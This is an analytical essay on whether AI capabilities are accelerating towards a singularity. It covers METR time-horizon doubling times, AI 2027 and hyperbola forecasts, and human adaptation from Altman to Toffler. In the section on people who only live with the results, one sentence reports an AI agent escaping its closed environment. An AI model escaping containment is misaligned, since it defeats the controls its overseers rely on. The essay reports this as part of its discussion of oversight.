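*METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* gives two doubling times for the period since 2023, 165 days under the old version and 131 days under the new one. The drop comes from new tasks and new testing software, not from faster progress. It is also within the margin of error, since the old estimate's range in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) goes down to 129 days. For the period since 2019, the two versions agree almost exactly, at 196 days.

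Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

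The doubling time has therefore roughly halved since METR's first report, but there is little sign that it fell further during 2026. When version 1.1 came out, the LessWrong essay already estimated that growth was tenfold a year, which means doubling every 3.6 months. The essay predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because companies could not keep rapidly increasing the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for long. The November figures don't yet show this slowdown.

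Forecasts have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt thought very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, more than three times what GPT-5 reached. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Seven weeks later she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

### When the tasks are too short

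Cotra changed her mind because of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon was about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the increase could have been anything from almost no doublings to nearly four.

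The interval is so wide because the test had too few hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. When a model passes nearly all of them, the estimate of its horizon depends on a handful of the longest. Since May 2026 METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that set of tasks.

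The new set includes much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for them are estimates. Timing several people on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive, so this problem will get worse as AI improves.

Errors in the human times matter less for the doubling time than for the horizon itself. If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although a consistent error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR had hired better people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler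 did not have the data to check this.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not take the same amount of improvement, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than thirty-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024. On this analysis, the doublings since then have taken more improvement, so the horizon may understate the recent speed-up.

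### Other measures of the speed-up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It compared the curves by fitting each one to the data up to a certain date and checking how well it predicted the next six months.

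Three of the four measures had clearly sped up. Overall, they were best described by two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024 and work through a problem in writing before they answer. The second line starts higher and is two to three times as steep. Because Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, this means the horizon switched once from one exponential to a faster one. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely.

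WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training, so the acceleration may cover a narrower range of tasks than the headline figures suggest.

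There is also some evidence of a second speed-up. In early November 2026, METR published an assessment of progress inside Anthropic. It found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The earlier period already included the first reasoning models. Two increases in quick succession look more like a series of shrinking intervals than a single increase does.

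However, this evidence comes from one company, which did not let METR publish most of the data. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a smaller acceleration also fits well, with a sudden jump for Anthropic's larger Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

The investor and author Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that we can infer little about real work from such measures. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about research tasks inside their own companies, he finds an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. The horizon at OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would imply. This may be partly because people gave better systems harder work, which would hide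 some of the improvement. But a doubling time measured on tidy, checkable tasks does not carry over to everything researchers do.

### AI 2027 and the 10 per cent rule

The best-known forecast to use shortening doubling times is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. One of the models behind it extended METR's trend until AI could replace the best human programmers. The model allowed the time horizon's doubling time to stay constant, lengthen, or shorten by 10 per cent with each doubling.

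Suppose that the first doubling takes four months. The next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and so on, and the total is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

Ten doublings take 26 months and turn a one-hour horizon into about six months of full-time work. Infinitely many more follow in the next 14 months, after which the horizon would be infinite, meaning perfect reliability on this kind of task. If the first doubling began when *AI 2027* appeared, this would happen in August 2028.

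In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal attacked this choice in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objecting that the forecasters had picked the 10 per cent figure instead of fitting it to METR's data. Another objection was that the result hardly depends on how capable AI is today. The 40 months are the same for any starting horizon. Even for a finite target, the starting point matters little: starting from one second instead of one hour delays a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, by only nine months. With a constant doubling time of four months, the delay would be almost four years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shrinkage and very little on the measurements.

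Lifland replied that the critique had found real errors, and the authors revised the model but defended its shrinking doubling times. People can complete projects of almost any length, so if AI ever matches them at all lengths, its time horizon must become infinite at a finite date. That cannot happen with a constant doubling time. This is a reasonable argument that the doubling time will have to shrink eventually, but it does not show that the shrinking had started by 2025 or that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

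The reply also works better for a different measure. METR requires a 50 per cent success rate at every task length, although people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI with the human success rate at each length. It argues that the data support growth towards infinity at a finite date on that measure, but not yet on METR's.

The first results after *AI 2027* fell short of its chart. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's scores, and a reader, β-redex, replied that the chart's accelerating line reached four hours at the end of 2025 for tasks done with 80 per cent reliability. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes, and no other model released that year came close to four hours.

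At the end of 2025 the group replaced its method with the AI Futures Model, in which the time horizon depends on effective computing power rather than directly on the date. Each doubling may still need less improvement than the last, but the model calculates separately how fast improvements arrive and how much AI speeds them up. The group now forecast the full automation of coding about three years later than it had with the 2025 model, mainly because it assumed smaller gains from partly automated research.

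Progress then turned out to be faster than they expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 per cent. All of them now expect an AI system that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Within about twelve months, the forecast moved years later and then more than a year earlier, so it should carry a wide margin of error.

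### Two attempts to fit a hyperbola

Soon after GPT-5 appeared, a LessWrong post, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, tried to estimate the date of the singularity directly from METR's data. It fitted the formula H = A/(t* − t)^q, where H is the time horizon, A is a constant and t* is the date at which H becomes infinite. The exponent q sets the shape of the curve, and each value of q gave a different t*.

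| Exponent q | Horizon becomes infinite on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

Higher exponents fitted better, but the post ruled out values above 3. It assumed that a model able to do month-long tasks could soon do any task, so the singularity should come no more than a few months later. It credited this idea to Nikola Jurkovic of METR, who replied in the comments that he hadn't meant to suggest it.

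The post reported that even the ordinary hyperbola, with q = 1, had only a third of the error of an exponential. But a reader called gjm noticed that it had fitted the two curves differently. It fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves, so the latest models mattered most, because a 10 per cent error is 12 minutes for a two-hour horizon but 6 seconds for a one-minute horizon. It fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10 per cent error counts the same everywhere. It then compared the two curves by their errors on the horizons themselves. When gjm fitted both curves to the horizons, the exponential had an error of 0.107 and the hyperbola with q = 2 had 0.141. The exponential also fitted better when both used logarithms. The post's author agreed and added a correction at the top.

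The first three dates in the table have passed. The third fell two days after von Foerster's doomsday, 13 November 2026, and the longest time horizon METR reported that month was about a working week.

Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) is partly a joke, with a date calculated to the millisecond and a countdown. Pedersen collected five series: scores on MMLU (a general-knowledge test for language models), the number of tokens a dollar buys, the gaps between major model releases, the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot, and the number of new papers about "emergence", meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly in AI systems. He fitted a hyperbola to each series, trying many dates for the singularity. If a series curves towards a date, the fit should be best at that date and get worse on either side. If the series is closer to a straight line, the fit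 keeps improving as the date moves later.

Of the five series, only the one for papers on emergence had a best-fitting date, a Tuesday in July 2034. The other four had no influence on that date, so it did not change when Pedersen corrected three MMLU scores that a reader had found to be wrong. He concluded that machines are improving steadily while people are "freaking out" faster and faster.

But the other four series are weak evidence of steady improvement. The Copilot series has only two points. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they could never follow a hyperbola to infinity. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line on that scale means exponential growth.

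Pedersen's test also cannot distinguish a hyperbola from an exponential, because it only checks for an upward curve. For a quantity that doubles once a year (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), his method finds a clear best date for a singularity about a year and a half after the last point, with an R² above 0.999. But exponential growth has no singularity. The count of papers on emergence may well be growing exponentially too.

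### Telling the curves apart

METR says an exponential fits its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. But that comparison leaves out less extreme kinds of acceleration, and *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that the data hardly help in choosing between several shapes, including steady growth, acceleration and levelling off. Forecasts differ widely depending on which shape is used.

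Critics have used the same uncertainty to argue for a slowdown. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that a plateau fits about as well as an exponential, and *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, fits an S-curve whose midpoint has already passed. METR answers that small changes in the data can give such a curve very different ceilings. Later results have also fit the S-curve poorly. If it describes the horizon itself and not its logarithm, the horizon could at most double after the midpoint, but the best horizon has grown from about five hours at the start of 2026 to about a working week now.

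The *AI 2027* pattern shows why past data are so little help in telling whether doubling times are shortening. Going back six years from the point where a doubling takes four months, the earlier doublings took 4.4 months, 4.9, 5.5 and so on. Those six years contain nearly ten doublings, or one every 7.4 months on average, which is close to the seven months METR found. The best-fitting exponential with a constant doubling time of 7.4 months stays within a factor of about 1.5 of the curve throughout, and the margin of error on Opus 4.6 alone is wider than that.

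The curves separate after those six years. The table shows how many times larger the horizon becomes on both curves and on a third, where the doubling time switches once to a constant 3.6 months.

| Months later | Constant, 7.4 months | Constant, 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 24 | 10 | 100 | 400 |
| 30 | 17 | 320 | 9,000 |
| 36 | 30 | 1,000 | 3.8 million |
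| 40 | 43 | 2,200 | infinite |

A year of data is enough to rule out the slow exponential, and the growth since early 2025 has ruled it out. The fast exponential and the shrinking doublings both give a tenfold increase over a year, so telling them apart takes longer. If month zero is April 2025, the two differ by only a factor of two at the start of December 2026. By October 2027 the gap would be nearly thirtyfold, too large to be obscured by measurement error, provided METR has tasks long enough to measure it.

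Analysts could get an earlier answer by measuring the most recent doublings separately, on a single version of the test, instead of averaging over several years. On the *AI 2027* pattern, a doubling should now take about two months, but the average since January 2024 would still be close to 3.6 months, the figure in METR's latest report. If the most recent doublings also take 3.6 months, the pattern is wrong, at least if it is assumed to start in January 2024 with each doubling 10 per cent shorter than the last.

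Even a confirmed fall in the doubling time to two months would not establish a singularity, because a double exponential could also produce it. On the *AI 2027* pattern, the doubling time halves in 20 months, then in another 10, then in another 5, while on a double exponential every halving takes 20 months. At month 30, the doubling time would be 1 month on the *AI 2027* pattern and 1.4 months on the double exponential, a difference that today's measurements could easily miss.

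The generation time is also worth tracking, because on Ord's analysis a singularity would require it to keep falling towards zero. Release dates are a poor guide to it, because companies choose them partly for commercial reasons. A better measure would be the time from the start of work on one system to the start of work on the successor it helps to build. AI companies know this figure and could publish it.

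## Does the argument need people to keep pace?

The argument needs people to keep pace only if progress depends on their work. If every cycle of improvement includes work that only people can do, their speed limits progress, and a finite-time singularity is impossible unless the time they take also shrinks towards zero. If machines do all the work and people only live with the results, progress can move faster than people can adapt. Kurzweil and Vinge also describe a future in which people keep up because technology has changed them.

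### People as part of the process

Engineers decide what to build, volunteers test new drugs, customers pay for products, and regulators approve them. Faster machines shorten only some of this work.

In an invented example, developing a new generation of computers takes two years. Machines can do 1.8 years of the work, and only people can do the other 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Each generation is twice as fast as the last, so the machine work takes half as long each time, while the human work always takes about ten weeks.

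| Cycle | Machine work, years | Human work, years | Total, years | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0.425 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.113 | 0.2 | 0.313 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.204 | 98% |

Infinitely many cycles would fit into 3.6 years if they involved no human work. The human work makes every cycle take more than 0.2 years, so fewer than five fit into any year and nothing becomes infinite at a finite date. Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job cannot make the whole job shorter than the remaining parts. In the tenth cycle, even an infinitely fast computer would save less than 2 per cent of the time.

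Nearly five cycles a year would still be very fast. Thirty-two cycles would fit into the first ten years, making the computers more than four billion times as fast as at the start. At the original pace of one cycle every two years, they would be only 32 times as fast.

A singularity becomes possible again if the time needed for human work also shrinks quickly enough. If this work took 10 per cent less time in each cycle than in the one before, it would add up to two years in total, and the singularity would come after 5.6 years. But by the fifty-first cycle, people would have about nine hours to do what had once taken them ten weeks. Hiring more people would help only with tasks that they can divide.

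Medicine requires a lot of human time that is hard to shorten. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, mentions a trial of rentosertib, a lung disease drug that its makers designed with generative AI. The trial is expected to involve 320 patients over 52 weeks. A better model might design the next drug in an afternoon, but it would not shorten a year of observing patients.

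AI research needs much less human time, and most of that time could disappear if AI systems took over the research. Companies can also add human time on purpose. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. If every model helped build the next, that wait alone would limit the company to 26 generations a year.

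Altman discussed a stricter proposal on the podcast of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz on 6 December 2026. According to an edited Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), a host asked him about a new proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI companies release each model to the public before training further. Altman agreed with the aim but was unsure about the method. Such a rule would make the public's experience with each model part of the cycle.

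### People who only live with the results

An AI company can use a new model for its own research before anyone outside has heard of it. If AI systems did all of that research, the loop would need no users, and its speed would not depend on whether teachers, courts or hospitals had adapted to the previous model. The company would still need money and electricity, but investors might supply both in advance.

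In this case, if people fail to adapt, it affects their welfare and their control over the technology, but not the growth curve. People might lose their jobs faster than they could learn new ones, or be unable to tell what the systems around them were doing. Ord warns that automating AI research could make AI's capabilities advance faster relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to understand and respond. Each new model might also be so much more capable than the last that society could not first learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

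Cryptography is a current example. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects internet traffic. Sanders reports that US agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. But replacing the old methods means changing a vast number of systems. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have brought forward their own deadline for the replacement to the first half of 2027, according to 凤凰网. Models can go on finding weaknesses whether or not the replacement is finished.

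One of the podcast's hosts similarly thought that every technology since fire has had good and bad sides, but that people used to have time to reduce the harm and no longer do.

People who cannot adapt may also try to stop the process, and if they succeed, they become part of it again. They can vote for a ban, refuse permission for a data centre or switch a system off. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment it was supposed to run in. Such failures can slow progress, but only while people notice them and can still intervene.

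### People changed by technology

Kurzweil does not expect people to keep pace as they are. In his forecasts, biological intelligence stays about the same for fifty years while machine intelligence keeps multiplying. He expects people to combine their own knowledge, skills and "personality quirks" with the power of computers, which he calls a "merger of man and machine". He expects human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). He expects microscopic robots to enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect it to computers.

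Since the biological part of a merged mind hardly changes, almost all of the growth would be in the machine part. If the biological part still had to understand and approve each important decision, the human time in the invented example would return. If it did not, the machine would have kept pace, but it is less clear that the person would have. Kurzweil would reply that the machine part belongs to the person as much as the brain does. That is a view about personal identity, which cannot be settled by looking at computing trends.

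Vinge called his version intelligence amplification. It covers two of the four routes to superhuman intelligence in his 1993 essay, computer interfaces and biological improvement of the brain. It could begin modestly, with people and computers working as a team. He thought it might be easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge's notes for a talk, describes amplification as a possible "radical endpoint" of research on human-computer interfaces.

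Vinge did not think amplification would necessarily be safe, because people have inherited a tendency towards deadly competition. He suggested that a mind built from scratch might be gentler. But he thought people had some influence over how the singularity began. He called them "the initiators" and compared them to whatever sets off an avalanche, though he admitted that the right nudge might be hard to identify.

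The modest form of amplification already exists. A programmer can do more with an AI assistant than without one, and needs no change to the brain. But as the assistant takes over more of the thinking, the programmer contributes less to the work and increasingly just asks for results.

Changing the brain itself is at a much earlier stage. The best-documented implants restore abilities that people have lost. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University described one that let a woman who had lost her speech to ALS communicate at 62 words a minute by trying to speak, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported an implant that identified 97.5 per cent of a patient's intended words correctly, at about half the Stanford speed. These are impressive medical results, but neither implant exceeds ordinary human speech.

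The brain implant that the company Neuralink first placed in a person in January 2024 has 1,024 electrodes, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. If the number of electrodes in implants followed the same trend from 2024, it would reach about 8,000 in 2045 and a million in the 2090s.

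This check is rough, because a useful connection may not need to reach most neurons, AI could speed up the engineering, and Kurzweil is counting on tiny robots instead of wires. But a merger by 2045 requires progress much faster than the trend. It also requires surgeons, volunteers, regulators and years of follow-up to find out whether a device is safe. People's biological pace therefore partly limits how fast the technology that is supposed to free them from it can be developed.

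### Trends that people produced

The past trends cited in this debate come from a time when people could keep up with new technology. They invented each technology, learned to use it, paid for it and used it to build the next one. For example, the engineers who designed the chips of the 1990s had learned to work with the computers of the 1980s. These trends are evidence of how fast technology advances when people can keep up.

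Anyone who extends these trends to a singularity faces a dilemma. If people remain part of the process, each interval includes some human time, and the intervals cannot shrink to nothing. If people drop out, the forecast applies a trend to conditions unlike those that produced it. Progress without people might be slower than the old trend or much faster, but the old trend cannot be used to predict which. Von Foerster's population curve failed for a similar reason, once richer families began to have fewer children.

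The best reply is that automation provides a new cause, so the forecast does not need the old trend to continue. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his essay, Vinge (1993) says the "precise cause" of the coming change is the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. Such entities could think faster than people and design their own successors. The growth phases Ord describes depend on the same change, from research at human speed to research at machine speed.

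Vinge's argument mostly avoids the dilemma. He used the trend in computer hardware, which people had produced, to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive. He based his predictions of what would happen afterwards on the abilities of the new minds. The trend therefore only had to last until the machines could take over.

Kurzweil is more open to challenge, because he extends the same trend through the handover and on to the end of the century. He defends this by saying that the trend already includes the machines, but that defence assumes the acceleration will continue and concludes that a new cause must sustain it. Someone who doubts that the acceleration will continue has no reason to accept that conclusion.

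The reply about automation succeeds, but it changes what counts as evidence. The case now depends on the returns to AI research, how many experiments available computers can run, and how short the generation time can get. Existing measurements of these are uncertain and cover only a few years. The long gap between the origin of life and the first animals isn't evidence about any of them, and the date of 2045 loses most of its historical support.

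The new cause must also replace people wherever they slow the cycle, not only in research. An AI scientist can replace a human scientist, but not the patient in a drug trial or the customers whose payments fund the next data centre. How much firms and laws delay technology is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between software and medicine.

### What Sam Altman assumes about adaptation

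In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay, Altman expects progress to keep accelerating and says that "people are capable of adapting to almost anything". He mostly describes people as living with the results of progress. He expects them to lose whole classes of jobs, find new things to do and get used to new wonders. Nothing in the essay suggests that progress would slow if they failed to adapt.

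Part of his evidence is that people who see AI write a beautiful paragraph soon stop being amazed and wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. This shows that they get used to AI quickly, which is only one part of human adaptation. People can stop being surprised by a system that writes software even if they haven't learned a new trade and their government hasn't passed a new law. He allows much more time for institutions to change. He expects a new social contract to emerge gradually over a few decades, but imagines that people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next.

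His other evidence is historical, especially the change in jobs after the industrial revolution. He also compares progress to a smooth exponential curve, which looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, and concludes that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly".

The comparison with a curve is reassuring only if the doubling time stays constant. Suppose people need five years to adjust to a change. If technology doubles in power every five years, it becomes twice as powerful during each adjustment, and people who coped with the last doubling have some reason to expect to cope with the next. If the doubling time falls to one year, technology becomes 32 times as powerful in five years.

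Altman expects something like this, writing that AI may do a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month. At a decade a month, five years would bring 600 years of research at the old pace. The industrial revolution gives little guidance about adjusting to that pace. *Thanks For the Memos*, a commentary on Altman's essay, asks "then what?" after following his forecast through robots that build robots to true superintelligence and further growth.

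OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* treats adaptation as dependent on the kind of AI that arrives. It describes two schools of thought. In one, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, and develops in ways that give people and society a chance to adapt. The other involves superintelligence and is a separate case. The 2025 essay uses the history of normal technologies to offer reassurance about superintelligence.

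By late 2026 Altman no longer took adaptation for granted. In August he said that "society and the model will evolve together". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) explains this as a hope that social choices will steer AI. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a statement quoted by Landymore, Altman added that the limits could rise with confidence in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow".

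This proposal would make people part of the process again. Suppose a rule limits AI to m times human ability. If m stays fixed and human ability grows by 1 per cent a year, AI at the limit can also improve by only 1 per cent a year. Faster progress would require a larger m, which better safety methods would have to justify. AI could not become infinitely capable in a finite time unless people did too or the rule stopped limiting it.

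The rule would need a way to compare AI with people. Constantin reports that OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but has not said where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. Perplexity can rank models, but it is a poor measure of their lead over people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than humans, although they were far worse than people at most other things. OpenAI also suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which is closer to the rule's purpose.

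*Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on the podcast in December, Altman agreed with people in San Francisco who think that "we are on the eve of the singularity". He had written in his 2025 essay that the takeoff had already started, and in July 2026 he said that the singularity had begun. On the podcast he also asked how people were supposed to live through it. In the essay he had expected it to feel "impressive but manageable". Now, according to 凤凰网, he found his odd sense of time the strangest part. When a host suggested that history no longer offered any guidance, he did not object, though he had relied on history in the essay.

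He remained optimistic about how easily people learn to use AI. In the same transcript, he says that a child or an 85-year-old who has never tried ChatGPT can soon do remarkable things with its voice mode. That is good evidence that the product is easy to use. But he wanted a limit so that people could still understand what is happening and predict what comes next, and an easy voice mode does not necessarily help them understand the system behind it.

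Sanders reports that Altman told the hosts the limit need not last forever, because "people will get smarter". According to the Chinese transcript, he had in mind clearer explanations from machines, major discoveries in biology, and neural interfaces. He did not say how quickly any of them would work. Biology and neural interfaces would probably take many years, so people would have to rely mainly on explanations at first. Those explanations would come from the same systems that people are trying to keep under control, and would help only if the systems were honest and people could check what they were told.

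## How fast do people adapt to new technology?

Altman wrote in 2025 that people can adapt to almost anything, a belief that the American writer Alvin Toffler had called glib in *Future Shock* (1970). Toffler argued that people can cope with only so much change, and that researchers could find out how much. He expected accelerating change to push millions of people in rich countries past their limits by the end of the century, leaving them confused, apathetic or physically ill.

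Toffler coined the term "future shock" in 1965 by analogy with culture shock, the confusion travellers feel in a country where familiar signals have new meanings. Unlike travellers, people whose own society has changed cannot return to the one they knew.

He divided the psychological side of future shock into three kinds of overload:

- Sensory overload comes from surroundings that change too fast or too erratically for the senses to follow.
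- Cognitive overload comes from having to think about more new information than the brain can process in the time available.
- Decision overload comes from having to make too many unfamiliar choices, for which habit offers no answer.

Toffler admitted that there was little direct evidence about overstimulated people, and some of the evidence he used came from war. During the Second World War, a British soldier fighting behind Japanese lines in Burma fell asleep under machine-gun fire. Toffler blamed overstimulation rather than ordinary tiredness. But such soldiers were also in constant danger, so their collapse is weak evidence about the effect of rapid change by itself.

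Toffler also drew on a laboratory experiment in Stockholm, where the researcher Lennart Levi showed young office workers a different film on each of four nights. Their stress hormones fell during a travelogue but rose during a war film, a thriller and even a comedy. Toffler concluded that novelty strains the body whether or not people enjoy it, and that the strain accumulates. But the experiment measured only brief rises in hormones, which don't show that the strain accumulates or makes people ill.

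### Life changes and sick sailors

Toffler's best evidence came from Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, psychiatrists who in 1967 published a scale of how much a person's life has changed. *The social readjustment rating scale* (Wallace, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes their method. Holmes and Rahe listed 43 events and asked 394 people to rate how much readjustment each one requires, given a value of 500 for marriage. They then divided the average ratings by ten, so marriage counts for 50 points, the death of a spouse for 100, moving house for 20 and a holiday for 13. A person's score is the total for all the listed events they experienced in the past year, including the happy ones.

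Rahe and Ransom Arthur, a Navy doctor, tested the scale on the crews of three US cruisers, about 3,000 men. The men reported their recent life changes before a six-month voyage, and the researchers later checked the ships' medical records. Toffler reported that the tenth of the men with the most life change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the tenth with the least.

In 1970, Rahe and his colleagues published results for about 2,700 men that showed a weak correlation between life change and illness. It was 0.118, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Life change therefore accounted for about 1.4 per cent of the variation in illness (0.118 squared).

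Both results can be true. If the standard deviation of the illness figures was about equal to their average, a correlation of 0.118 would put the top tenth about 20 per cent above the average and the bottom tenth about 20 per cent below it, a ratio of 1.5. Comparing the extremes makes the effect easy to see, but nearly all the differences between individual sailors had other causes.

Later researchers found somewhat stronger effects, but not large ones. Wallace and colleagues cite a review concluding that life events explain at most 9 per cent of the variation in illness. Some items on the scale, such as a change in sleeping habits, may be symptoms of illness rather than causes.

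Much more dramatic figures still circulate. *How Stress Is Related to Age, Education, Physical Activity, Body Mass Index*, a study of Polish men, repeats the claim that a score above 300 means a 79 per cent chance of illness within two years. Early studies of life change mostly asked people to recall past changes, and people who have been ill may search their memories for a reason. The Navy study avoided this problem by asking about the changes first.

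Rahe and Arthur themselves became more cautious in *Life Change and Illness Studies* (1976). They noted that most studies reported only group averages, and that about 30 per cent of people with very high scores in the early work did not become ill in the following year. They thought the outcome depended on how people saw the changes, how well they coped and whether they had others to turn to.

One later finding does support Toffler. Wallace and colleagues describe a study of Florida residents in which the full list of events predicted symptoms of stress better than the unwelcome events alone. Pleasant changes may therefore also cause some strain.

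But none of the 43 events is the arrival of a new technology. To argue from the sailors' illnesses that rapid technological change would overwhelm society, Toffler had to assume that faster change brings more of the events on the list. It may bring more changes of job and home, but it has also prevented many early deaths, which are among the worst events a family can face. Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?* quotes the philosopher Alfred Nordmann on his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. During her lifetime, electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers arrived, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent.

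Toffler's forecast of future shock did not come true by 2000. "Future shock" never became a medical diagnosis. Toffler had counted vandalism and random violence among its symptoms, but the rate of violent crime in the United States fell by about a third between 1991 and 2000, while the web was spreading. The critic Ted Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* argues that the exact opposite of the forecast happened. Toffler could reply that the forecast was never tested if technology outside computing slowed down after 1970, as Quiggin and Nordmann believe. He could then keep his theory of human limits, but he would have to give up the claim that change was accelerating, which was why the limits seemed urgent.

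### Getting used to things

Psychologists who study happiness have often reached the opposite conclusion from Toffler's. According to the "hedonic treadmill" theory, people return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad events. A 1978 study compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 other people from the same area. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their happiness at 4.0 and the comparison group at 3.8. But the paralysed people rated theirs at 3.0, so even this study found that adaptation has limits. The researchers also measured everyone only once, so they could not follow anyone's recovery.

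Studies that follow people for years have weakened adaptation theory. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* quotes the psychologist Richard Lucas, who concluded that "adaptation is not inevitable, and life events do matter".

A 2012 meta-analysis by Maike Luhmann and colleagues combined 188 publications. According to *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being*, it found that the happiness from marriage and childbirth faded, but losing a spouse, divorce and unemployment lowered well-being for a long time. *Predicting wellbeing over one year using sociodemographic factors* adds that individuals differed greatly, and some adapted to events that others never adapted to.

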